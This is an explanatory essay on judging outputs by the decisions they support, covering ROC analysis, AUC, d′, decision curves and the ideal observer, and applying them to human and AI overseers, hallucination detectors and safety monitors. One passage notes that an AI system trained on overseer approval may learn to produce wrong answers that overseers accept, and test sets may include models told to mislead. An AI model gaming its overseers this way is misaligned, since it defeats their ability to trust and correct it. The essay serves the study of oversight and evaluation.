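# Judging AI outputs by the decisions they support

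## What it means to judge an output by the decision it supports

Task-based evaluation measures the quality of an output by how well someone decides after using it. The evaluator picks a decision, has a person or program make it using the output, and counts how often the decision is correct. The output can be a medical scan, a summary, a translation or a chatbot's answer. Most AI evaluation instead measures surface fidelity, either by having a program compute how closely the output resembles a reference or by having a reader rate how good it looks. Imaging scientists have argued for decades that surface fidelity is an unreliable guide to whether a scan helps a doctor, and they have developed theory and methods for measuring that help directly. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, face a similar choice about what to score.

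A medical image can score well on similarity to a reference image and still make a tumour hard to see. *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* (Breger, Biguri and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that simulated lung CT scans at less than a tenth of the usual X-ray dose and used five algorithms to reconstruct the images. ItNet, a machine learning method that had won a CT reconstruction challenge, came closest to the reference on all three similarity scores. But its image was very smooth, which the tumour was much harder to see in, and some lung structures differed from those in the reference. A grainier image from another algorithm, FBPConvNet, kept the shape of the tumour best but ranked second from last on the same three scores. The researchers assessed this one scan by eye and did not count how many tumours a radiologist would have missed, so the example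 shows that the scores can go wrong but not how often they do.

### The task, the cases, the observer and the figure of merit

Harrison Barrett, an optical scientist at the University of Arizona, and Kyle Myers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did much to build the alternative. Barrett began a series of papers with *Objective assessment of image quality* (1990), and the two later wrote a textbook, *Foundations of Image Science* (2004). *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose* (2015), a later review they wrote with colleagues, states their premise most plainly: nobody can rigorously say how good a medical image is without reference to the medical purpose it serves. On this view, a quality score has no meaning until the evaluator has answered four questions, which Kupinski and Myers list in *Short Course on Image Quality* (2006): what information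 is wanted from the image, what objects will be imaged, how the information will be extracted, and what measure of performance will be used.

The information wanted from an image defines the task, which is always an inference about the patient. It may be a classification (is there a tumour, is it malignant) or an estimate (how large is it). *Objective task-based evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical imaging methods* (Jha, Myers and colleagues, 2021) adds tasks that combine the two, since nobody can measure a tumour's volume without finding it first. The task has to be specified quite finely, because a reader who knows where the lesion would be and only has to decide whether it is there has an easier job than one who has to search the whole lung. The best image can also depend on the task. Breger and colleagues point out that noise matters when a doctor is looking at lung tissue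 in a chest X-ray, but matters less when the doctor only wants to confirm the position of a tube.

The cases are the patients, together with the scanners and settings that produced their images. Any figure of merit is an average over a particular set of cases, so a result from one hospital's patients may not hold for another's. Jha and colleagues want evaluators to report the patients' sex, age and ethnicity, and how common the disease is among them, wherever these could affect performance.

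In this field, the "observer" is whoever or whatever performs the task. It can be a radiologist, a computer program, or the ideal observer, a mathematical construct that makes the best possible use of the data. The score depends on both the image and the observer. The National Academies' *IDR Team Summary 2*, the record of an interdisciplinary conference on imaging, notes that one image can get several scores from different observers doing different tasks.

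The figure of merit summarizes the observer's performance in one number. Kupinski and Myers ask that it be objective and calculable. Their candidates include the average error rate, the average loss from the decisions, and measures from the ROC curve, which plots performance at every decision threshold.

*Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* calls task-based assessment the accepted framework for evaluating medical imaging systems. However, Jha and colleagues complained in 2021 that evaluations of AI imaging methods typically ignored the task, and Breger and colleagues found much the same four years later.

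This is partly because studies with expert readers take so much labour that nobody could run one for every use of a general-purpose scanner, as Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) note in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. The conference teams raised deeper objections. A plain error count gives a missed large tumour in a dangerous place the same weight as a trivial miss. A system with the best average may still fail on the rare cases that matter most. And in exploratory work such as astronomy, there may be no known correct answer against which to score the decision.

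Barrett and colleagues use six stages that Fryback and Thornbury set out in the 1990s to rank evidence about diagnostic imaging: technical capacity, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the diagnosis, effect on treatment, patient outcomes, and outcomes for society. Counting correct detections provides evidence only up to the second stage. A scan can improve accuracy in a test without changing any patient's treatment.

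### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation of text

Researchers on language systems separately reached a related distinction. Galliers and Spärck Jones set out a general evaluation scheme in *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (1993), which they expanded into a book in 1996. A workshop summary, *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, reproduces the book's definitions. Intrinsic criteria concern a system's own objective, while extrinsic criteria concern its function, meaning its role in the purpose of the larger "set-up" of people and equipment around it. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is intrinsic, and how easily an editor can correct it is extrinsic. If the evaluator counts the editor as part of the system being tested, the speed of producing a finished translation becomes intrinsic, and the extrinsic criterion is whether the translation is useful to, say,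 a scientist scanning the foreign literature.

Later writers simplified this. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) defines an intrinsic method as one that evaluates a text by itself, and an extrinsic method as one that measures how the text affects people performing a task. Human ratings of quality are intrinsic by this definition, because a person who gives a summary four out of five has not used it for anything.

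Karen Spärck Jones argued for many years that language systems should be judged by their use. *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994) observed that a summarising system has no correct outputs, "only utility judgements". *Automatic language and information processing* (2001) discusses speech recognition, which is usually scored by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript relative to the number spoken. If the transcript exists so that a search engine can find the recording, word order and small words like "the" hardly matter, because indexing discards them. An error rate over index terms would fit that use better. If the transcript feeds a spoken enquiry service, the system can ask the caller again, so a misheard word may do no harm. Spärck Jones credited controlled laboratory tests with real improvements in the technology, but objected to people reading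 them as evidence about use.

In *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, Belz (2009) criticizes how developers validate automatic scores. They check whether a score correlates with human ratings and discard the score if it doesn't. Nobody checks the ratings, so the procedure cannot reveal that the ratings are wrong. Belz cites a study by Law and colleagues in which doctors saw the same medical data as graphs and as written descriptions. The doctors rated the graphs more highly but made better diagnostic decisions with the text. In another experiment, on 15 systems that generate language, eight intrinsic measures agreed well with one another, but their correlations with three measures of task performance were either not significant or negative.

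Extrinsic evaluation is nevertheless uncommon. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which about 75% of published text generation systems relied on intrinsic methods, and their own informal look at newer papers suggested 90% or more. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is an exception, scoring market summaries by the trades that readers made. Evaluations can also be more or less extrinsic. Resnik and Lin (2010) describe testing a language analyser by its effect on a search engine, but warn that even this may be too far from real use, and suggest a laboratory test in which people use the engine to answer set questions.

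### Counting right and wrong decisions

The basic data for a yes-or-no task is a table of four counts. Suppose an observer reads 1,000 scans, 100 of which contain a lesion.

| | Lesion present | Lesion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Observer decides "present" | 90 (hits) | 45 (false alarms) |
| Observer decides "absent" | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct rejections) |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The column headings depend on ground truth, which here might come from biopsies or from the experimenter who put artificial lesions into the images. The detection rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of lesions that the observer finds (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false alarm rate is the share of lesion-free scans on which the observer reports a lesion (45 out of 900, or 5%). Specificity is the share of lesion-free scans on which the observer reports no lesion (855 out of 900, or 95%). The base rate is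 the share of all scans that contain a lesion, here 10%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 94.5% in this table. An observer who always answered "absent" without looking would score 90%. The share of positive reports that are correct also depends on the base rate. For this observer it is two thirds (90 of 135). If only one scan in a hundred contained a lesion, it would be about 15% with the same detection and false alarm rates.

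Both rates also depend on how readily the observer reports a lesion. In Myers's lecture *Image Quality*, the observer reduces each image to a single number and reports a lesion when that number passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so either one alone can mislead. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests in which people look for mistakes in AI-assisted work. If the examiner counts only the mistakes found, people do best by suspecting everything. To prevent this, the paper proposes putting true but surprising statements next to the errors and counting false alarms as well.

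### What the common proxy metrics compare

A proxy metric is a cheap score that stands in for the performance one cares about. The usual ones for images need a reference image. Root mean squared error (RMSE) compares the two pixel by pixel: take the difference at each pixel, square it, average the squares over the image to get the mean squared error (MSE), and take the square root. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, on which higher is better:

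PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. Because the error is an average over the whole image, a small local loss barely changes it. In a 512 × 512 image with brightness from 0 to 1, erasing a nodule of 10 × 10 pixels, so that each of those pixels is off by 0.5, gives a PSNR of 40.2 decibels. Keeping the nodule but adding faint grain everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.02, gives a PSNR of 34.0, so the image without the nodule scores six decibels better.

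The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images for brightness, contrast and structure, using the mean and variance of each patch and the covariance between them. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images. Standard software reports the average over all patches, and Breger and colleagues warn that this makes local errors easier to miss. They damaged an MRI scan in five ways, including cutting a hole in it. PSNR was the same for all five damaged scans, and the one with the hole did not stand out by its SSIM score.

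For text, BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short runs of words that the output shares with one or more references written by people. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures mainly how much of the output occurs in the reference. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, measures mainly how much of the reference occurs in the output. If the reference is "There is no evidence of a fracture" and the output is the opposite, "There is evidence of a fracture", every word of the output is in the reference, and six of the reference's seven words are in the output. BERTScore also gives credit for synonyms, because it compares lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each word or part of a word. In several studies of summaries that Gehrmann and colleagues review, metrics of this newer type tracked human judgments no better than ROUGE.

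These text scores were designed to predict human opinion; the U in BLEU stands for "understudy". If opinion is itself only a stand-in for usefulness, as Belz argues, then BLEU is two steps removed from usefulness.

Chatbot developers often collect people's opinions directly. In a preference vote, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one by their own standards, without checking either against a ground truth. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that ratings of a single chatbot reflect users' expectations more than the system's performance.

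An AI judge is a language model that scores an output, usually against a written rubric and sometimes against a reference. In *Rating the Pitch*, participants used a chatbot to recreate a target picture, and GPT-5 compared each result with the target for accuracy, layout, style and overall resemblance. Resemblance was the right measure because the task was to copy the picture. An AI judge is a proxy metric when it scores quality, but an observer when it has to accept or reject answers whose correctness the experimenter already knows. In the second case, the experimenter is scoring the judge's decisions.

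### An overseer who accepts or rejects an answer

Suppose a company wants to know whether its staff can supervise a model that answers technical questions. The imaging scheme would ask for four specifications:

- The task is to accept or reject each answer. The condition to detect is a wrong answer, so a correct rejection of a wrong answer counts as a hit.
- The observer is the overseer, in stated circumstances: for instance an engineer with fifteen minutes and no outside help, or a smaller language model with a fixed prompt.
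- The cases are a described set of questions with the model's answers to them, including how many of the answers are wrong and whether any come from a model with instructions to mislead.
- The figure of merit could be the detection rate at a false alarm rate of at most 5%, or the average cost of the decisions once the company has put a price on each kind of mistake.

The counterpart of the scan is most naturally everything the overseer sees. The company could show the answer alone, the answer with the model's reasoning, or the answer with a critique from a second model, and compare the decisions overseers make with each, as a hospital would compare reconstructions of a scan. An explanation that reads well but doesn't change the overseer's decisions would add no value by this measure.

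*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) comes close to this design. Its overseers are language models that accept or reject recommendations, some of which contain errors. The experimenters vary only the procedural trace that accompanies a recommendation, and compute hit rates and false alarm rates. They also record whether an overseer that rejects a bad recommendation names the criterion it violated, since an overseer that rejects everything will score hits by accident. They illustrate their terms with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 58%. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, an overseer with those rates would reject 621 out of every thousand, but only 99 of those would be wrong. Accepting everything would produce fewer mistakes overall, though it would let every bad recommendation through.

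Readers who compare studies have to check which event each study counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the opposite convention, in which accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm.

No published work seems to apply the whole imaging framework to alignment. The case for doing so combines separate literatures, and some of its steps are better supported than others. Counting hits and false alarms carries over easily, because imaging scientists and oversight researchers both use signal detection theory, a general account of decisions under uncertainty. Ground truth is harder to carry over, because an imaging scientist can put a simulated lesion into a scan and know exactly where it is, whereas alignment researchers worry most about answers that no available person can check. They can test overseers on questions with known answers, but extending the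 results to harder questions requires a further inference.

An AI system, unlike a tumour, can also adapt to the person judging it. Developers train AI systems on scores, and a system trained to win an overseer's approval may learn to produce answers that the overseer wrongly accepts. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) raises a similar worry that a text metric can correlate well with human judgment and still give a language system an incentive to raise its score without writing better text. A figure of merit based on decisions could have the same weakness if developers trained systems on it.

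## Scoring decisions with ROC curves

Suppose two diagnostic tests are each right for about 87% of the same 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. One test finds 70% of the sick patients and raises false alarms on 10% of the healthy ones. The other finds 40% and raises false alarms on 4%. Metz (1979) used this invented example in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* to show that one pair of rates per test isn't enough to tell which test is better. The test that finds 40% may carry less information about the disease, or it may carry just as much and the doctors who read it may want stronger evidence before they call a patient sick. To find out, an evaluator has to vary the threshold for calling a patient sick and plot the two rates against each other, which gives the ROC curve.

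ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". The name comes from radar, where engineers first used the method. Green and Swets explained how to use it to study human perception in their textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Charles Metz, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, explained it to doctors in *Basic principles of ROC analysis* (1978) and reused much of that text in the 1979 paper.

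### From confidence ratings to a curve

A program that gives each case a numerical score is easy to re-score at any threshold. People are harder to re-score, because someone who has answered yes or no can't reliably say what they would have answered if they had been more cautious. Metz recommends a method from experimental psychology: ask for a confidence rating instead, from 1 (definitely or almost definitely negative) to 5 (definitely or almost definitely positive). These are Metz's simulated ratings for 50 cases with a disease and 60 without:

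| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present (50 cases) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| Disease absent (60 cases) | 30 | 19 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The evaluator starts with the strictest threshold, counting only a 5 as positive. That gives 22 hits out of 50 (a detection rate of 44%) and one false alarm in 60 (about 2%). Counting the 4s as positive too raises the detection rate to 68% and the false alarm rate to 5%. Adding the 3s gives 78% and 18%, and adding the 2s gives 90% and 50%. If every rating counts as positive, both rates are 100%. The evaluator plots these points with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, then joins them with straight lines or fits a smooth curve. The same procedure works for any observer that produces scores, including the Hotelling observer, a mathematical model that imaging scientists use as the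 reader in simulations.

The curve of an observer who guesses is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A good observer's curve rises steeply from the bottom left corner and then flattens out. A curve's position doesn't depend on the base rate, because each axis is a share of only one kind of case, but it does depend on which cases are in each group. Metz warns that where early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease, the curve will depend on the mix of the two. Similarly, an overseer's curve would depend on how many of the wrong answers in the test were subtly wrong.

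### AUC and d′

AUC, the area under the curve, is 0.5 for an observer who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It also equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Metz's data contain 50 × 60 = 3,000 pairs of one case with the disease and one without. The case with the disease has the higher rating in 2,407 pairs, and the ratings tie in 350. Counting each tie as half gives 2,582 out of 3,000, an AUC of 0.86. The area under the straight lines between the plotted points is exactly the same.

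*Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* (Metz, Starr and Lusted, 1976) credits Green and Swets with an experimental version of this result. In each trial, an observer sees two images, one with a lesion and one without, and says which has the lesion. The share of right answers equals the area under that observer's ROC curve.

The simplest mathematical model assumes that scores follow a normal distribution for each kind of case, with the same standard deviation for both. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Now take the score of a random positive case and subtract the score of a random negative one. The difference is also normal, with mean d′ and variance 2, because the two variances add. It is above zero with probability

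AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A d′ of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 gives 0.92, and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98.

Under this model, one pair of rates is enough to compute d′, which is the difference between the rates after each is converted to the matching point on a standard normal distribution. Of the two tests at the start of this section, the one that finds 70% of sick patients has a d′ of 1.8 and the one that finds 40% has a d′ of 1.5, so the former would be better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. But this assumes the two standard deviations are equal, and one point per test isn't enough to check that. Metz and colleagues warn that d′ can mislead when the curve has a different shape. Researchers often let the standard deviations differ, which Metz says fits most data on subjective judgments well.

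### Two detectors whose curves cross

Unequal standard deviations can make AUC a poor guide to which detector to use. Suppose a company screens an AI system's outputs with a detector that gives higher scores to outputs that look bad. Detector A follows the equal-variance model with d′ = 2. Detector B's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for good outputs, but mean 2.5 and standard deviation 2 for bad ones, so it gives some bad outputs very high scores and others ordinary ones. Its AUC is Φ(2.5/√(1² + 2²)), or 0.87.

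| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms | 14% | 38% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 37% | 53% |
| Detection rate at 10% false alarms | 76% | 73% |
| Detection rate at 20% false alarms | 88% | 80% |

The curves cross at a false alarm rate of 6.7%, where both detectors catch 69% of the bad outputs.

Suppose the system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and the company sets each detector's threshold to allow 1% false alarms. Both detectors then flag 999 of the 99,900 good outputs. A also flags 37 of the bad ones, and B flags 53. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are bad, is about 3.6% for A and 5% for B. The company's reviewers do almost the same amount of work with either detector but find 16 more bad outputs with B, so B is the better choice despite its lower AUC. A catches more bad outputs than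 B only at thresholds where the reviewers would have to read at least about 6,700 good outputs.

Computing d′ from one pair of rates would not fix the comparison, because the result for B varies with the threshold, which d′ is supposed to be independent of. It is 2.4 at a 1% false alarm rate and 1.9 at 10%.

### Base rate, costs and the best operating point

The 1% limit in this example was arbitrary. An evaluator who knows the base rate and the costs of the different mistakes can work out the best threshold. Lowering the threshold is worth doing as long as the extra hits save more than the extra false alarms cost. Metz and colleagues show that the average cost is lowest where the slope of the ROC curve equals

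slope = [(1 − p) / p] × [(C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FN − C_TP)]

Here p is the base rate, and the four C terms are the costs of a false alarm (C_FP), a correct rejection (C_TN), a miss (C_FN) and a hit (C_TP). ROC curves are steepest at the bottom left, where the threshold is strict. A rare condition or a high C_FP makes the required slope steep, so the threshold should be strict.

In the screening example p is 0.1%, so the first bracket is 999. Suppose correct decisions have zero loss and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The required slope is then about 10, or about 1 if a miss is 1,000 times as bad. The table gives each detector's best operating point and total loss for the 100,000 outputs, counting one false alarm as one unit.

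| Cost of a miss | Detector A: false alarm rate, detection rate, total cost | Detector B: false alarm rate, detection rate, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 1.6%, 44%, 7,200 | 0.7%, 51%, 5,600 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 15.9%, 84%, 31,700 | 9.4%, 72%, 37,100 |

Detector B is better when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, but A is better when a miss is as bad as 1,000. The detectors and the outputs are the same in both rows.

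The formula assumes that costs can be added together. Metz and colleagues note that this fails for large risks of death, since a person can die only once. They concede that costs are hard to set, but argue that doctors who make these decisions every day already set them implicitly. Many evaluators of AI detectors avoid setting costs by fixing a false alarm rate, which is a rough substitute when the main limit is how many flagged outputs people can check.

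### The dispute over AUC

AUC is the average detection rate over every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. For a company that can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of good outputs, 99% of that range consists of operating points it would never use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, make this objection about detectors of harmful prompts, citing an earlier version by Carlini and colleagues, and recommend reporting the detection rate at a low false alarm rate instead. (AUROC is another name for AUC.)

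The usual reply is that AUC measures accuracy rather than usefulness. Zweig and Campbell, in *Receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) plots* (1993), distinguish the quality of the information a test provides, which they call accuracy, from the practical usefulness of that information. ROC plots measure accuracy over the full range of operating conditions. This helps a developer who doesn't yet know where users will set the threshold, or whose users differ in how they weigh errors. It also stops an observer from looking better merely by being more cautious.

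AUC also has a statistical advantage because it uses every case, whereas detection at 1% false alarms depends heavily on the few highest-scoring negatives. With 500 negative cases, only five can exceed the threshold. By Metz's formula for the error in a measured rate, a false alarm rate of 1% would then have a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points.

The reply supports using the ROC curve more than it supports using the area under it (AUC). When one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, that detector has the larger AUC and the better detection rate at any false alarm rate, so choosing by AUC gives the right detector whatever the relative harm of misses and false alarms. When the curves cross, AUC still ranks the detectors, but it weights every false alarm rate equally, which rarely reflects how harmful each error is to anyone using them. Metz thought crossing curves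 were possible but uncommon in imaging, and said that the choice would then have to depend on the diagnostic situation. How much the objection matters for AI detectors therefore depends largely on how often their curves cross, and recent papers include clear cases of crossing.

### Partial AUC, location and net benefit

Partial AUC restricts the averaging to a chosen range of false alarm rates. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average detection rate within it. Between 0 and 10% false alarms, this average is about 59% for Detector A and 64% for Detector B, which reverses the order given by the full AUC. The evaluator still has to justify the range, because between 0 and 20% A is narrowly ahead again, by 71% to 70%.

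The ordinary ROC curve also ignores location. An observer who misses the real lesion but mistakes noise elsewhere in the image for one gets credit for a hit. Metz and colleagues therefore defined the LROC curve (L for localisation), on which a detection counts as a hit only if the observer also locates the lesion correctly. It normally lies below the ROC curve, by an amount that depends on how precisely the observer has to locate the lesion. They also derived a way to predict the LROC curve from the ordinary one. They tested it on 50 images with a signal and 50 without, asking observers to name the quadrant where the signal was, and the results agreed with the prediction.

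LROC analysis usually assumes at most one lesion per image. The free-response ROC curve, or FROC, drops that limit by letting the observer mark any number of suspicious places and rate each mark. The vertical axis is the share of all lesions that the observer marked correctly, and the horizontal axis is the average number of false marks per image. Since false marks have no upper limit, the whole area under a FROC curve can't serve as a score between 0 and 1 as AUC does.

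Location matters for text too, because an overseer may reject a wrong answer over a sentence that was correct, and a long answer may contain several errors. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores detectors on each token (a word or part of a word) in answers known to be wrong. Its best detector has an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90 on four benchmarks. This tests whether the detector can find the error, but long errors count more than short ones because they contain more tokens. Counting each error once, as in FROC analysis, would avoid this.

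Neither a partial area nor a location requirement takes account of what the decisions are worth. Metz and colleagues already had a measure of average net benefit, but it required a cost for every outcome. Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), replaced those costs with one number, the threshold probability: the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. If treating a sick patient brings a profit P and treating a healthy one causes a loss L, the threshold probability is L/(L + P), as *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula as

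net benefit = (detection rate × base rate) − (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × w)

where w is the odds at the threshold probability. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold probability of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, so this doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

Their invented test for such cancers detects 40% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 10%, in men of whom 10% have the disease. At a threshold probability of 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, which is equivalent to finding three cancers per hundred men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone or no one has a net benefit of zero at this threshold. But for a man who would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk, the test's net benefit is 0.035, compared with 0.053 for biopsying everyone, so he should have the biopsy without taking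 the test first. A decision curve plots these comparisons over the range of threshold probabilities that reasonable people might hold.

The same calculation applies to the two detectors at a 1% false alarm rate. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, using A is as good as finding 27 of the 100 bad outputs with no false alarms, and using B is as good as finding 43.

Net benefit also reflects whether a model's predicted risks are accurate, which no ROC curve can show. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten would leave its AUC unchanged, because the order of the patients stays the same. But a man whose real risk was 40% would hear that it was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy he needed. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* gives a real case in which one prostate cancer model had a better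 AUC than another (0.67 against 0.61) but less reliable predicted risks, so a doctor could not choose between them on AUC alone.

### How recent papers score AI detectors

Much recent work uses AUC to evaluate methods for detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. *OpenHalDet* (2026) compares 16 detection methods, using AUC as its primary metric. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) adds the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, because hallucinations are often the rarer class.

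Precision takes the base rate into account, but this makes the area under a precision–recall curve hard to interpret. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests models that answer questions about medical images. One detection method has a precision–recall area of 77% on one model, but 76.5% of that model's answers were hallucinations, so random guessing would have done about as well. The method's AUC on the same answers was 50%, which is chance.

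A high AUC can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to thresholds. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks every AUC above 0.85 in its results against a baseline that uses only surface text similarity. If the detector's AUC isn't at least 0.05 higher than the baseline's, it may reflect how the benchmark was built rather than any ability to detect hallucinations.

Some papers also report results at a fixed operating point. *D²HScore* (2025) gives the false alarm rate at which a detector catches 95% of the positive cases. This suits a user who can't tolerate misses, but not the screening company above. To catch 95% of bad outputs, Detector A would flag 36% of the good ones and Detector B 79%. A would score better on this measure, but neither detector would be usable in practice at those thresholds.

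Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, report AUC next to the detection rate at 10% false alarms. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes. On long answers from a model with 70 billion parameters, their best probe had an AUC of 0.90 but caught only 72% of the invented items at 10% false alarms, which they judged too unreliable for practical use. On mathematics problems, the two measures ranked the probes differently. One probe had an AUC of 0.875 and caught 65% of wrong answers, while a simpler probe had an AUC of 0.864 and caught 69%.

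Noise in the labels limits how strict a threshold is worth testing. An AI model with web search decided which details were invented. In a check with known errors, it found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details. Many apparent false alarms could therefore be real detections, and a result at a false alarm rate of 0.1% or even 1% would be hard to interpret.

Papers on harmful-content classifiers more often report detection at a low false alarm rate, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), an existing classifier caught none of 105 test requests at a 0.1% false alarm rate, 24% at 1% and 68% at 10%. A version with further training caught 47%, 89% and 98% at the same rates.

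Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared their classifier with seven other models on a benchmark they also built. They began with F1, a score that combines precision and the detection rate at one threshold. On harmful requests, their classifier scored 88.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, scored 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. At a 10% limit, the two were close again, catching 88.6% and 87.3%.

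DeepSeek dropped because its scores cluster near 0 and 1. At its default setting it already flagged 8.6% of safe requests, and many of those scored as high as the harmful ones. A threshold strict enough to remove them therefore removed many true detections too. A smaller safety model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, had an F1 of only 76.5% but caught 66.1% at the 5% limit, far more than DeepSeek. These figures come from a benchmark where 46% of the requests were harmful. If one request in a thousand were harmful, only about 1.5% of the requests the best classifier flagged at this limit would be harmful.

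Tehabsim and colleagues found a real pair of detectors like A and B. They tested detectors that read a language model's internal signals to spot harmful prompts, and averaged the results over twelve kinds of prompt. On the model Llama-3, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.96 and a simple probe had 0.94. With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, MTK caught 17% of the harmful prompts and the probe caught 42%. At 5%, MTK caught 74% and the probe caught 68%. Small changes in the threshold could matter even more for a single kind of prompt. In one case on another model, MTK's detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

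A fixed false alarm rate is only meaningful if it holds for the traffic the detector will receive. Tehabsim and colleagues set the MTK detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, the rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but MTK then caught fewer harmful prompts.

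## What theory proves about information and decisions

An ROC curve depends on both the output and the observer. When an overseer's curve is poor, the answers may contain too little evidence of their mistakes, or the overseer may be failing to use that evidence. To find out which, imaging scientists calculate how well the best possible observer could do with the same data. Decision theorists use a more general form of this calculation to put a value on any piece of information.

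### The ideal observer

For a yes-or-no task, the ideal observer reduces the data to one number, the likelihood ratio:

Λ(g) = p(g | lesion present) / p(g | lesion absent)

Here g is the image, and the ratio is the probability of that image with a lesion divided by its probability without one. Suppose a certain kind of bright spot appears in 60% of scans with a lesion and 5% of scans without one, a ratio of 12. If 10% of all scans contain a lesion, the odds of a lesion before looking are 1 to 9. Seeing the spot multiplies those odds by 12, giving 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%.

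The ideal observer reports a lesion when the ratio passes a threshold. The threshold that minimizes average cost equals the best slope of the ROC curve from the last section, so it depends only on the base rate and the costs of each outcome. No other observer of the same data can have a higher detection rate at the same false alarm rate. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the ideal observer's performance as the upper limit for a detection task.

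A detector's score is not always a good substitute for the likelihood ratio. For Detector B from the last section, scores are much more spread out for bad outputs than for good ones, so a very low score is also evidence of a bad output. The likelihood ratio is 7.6 at a score of −4 and 7.0 at a score of 2.3. An ideal observer would find the output at −4 slightly more suspicious, but a simple threshold that flags high scores, including 2.3, would miss it.

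Computing the ratio exactly requires the probability of every possible image under both conditions, and most images have no formula for that probability. Li and colleagues approximate the ratio by training a neural network to tell the two kinds of simulated image apart.

### Processing cannot add information

Hospitals may run a scan through a denoising program before a doctor sees it. If the program works only from the scan, it can't give an ideal observer anything new. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let y be the truth about the patient, x the raw scan and z the denoised scan. Then

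I(x; y) ≥ I(z; y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, also prove the matching result for decisions. A classifier that makes the best possible use of z has an error rate at least as high as one that makes the best possible use of x.

An observer who has the raw scan could always run the denoising program and decide from the result, so having the raw scan can't leave them worse off than having only the denoised one. This argument holds for every task and every set of payoffs. It also applies to a summary computed from a patient's record or an explanation computed from a question and an AI system's answer.

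Processing can also discard information harmlessly. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) shows that the lowest achievable error rate rises only if the processing can produce the same output from data that favour one diagnosis and data that favour the other. A summary without the patient's phone number contains less information than the full record, but is just as good for choosing a drug.

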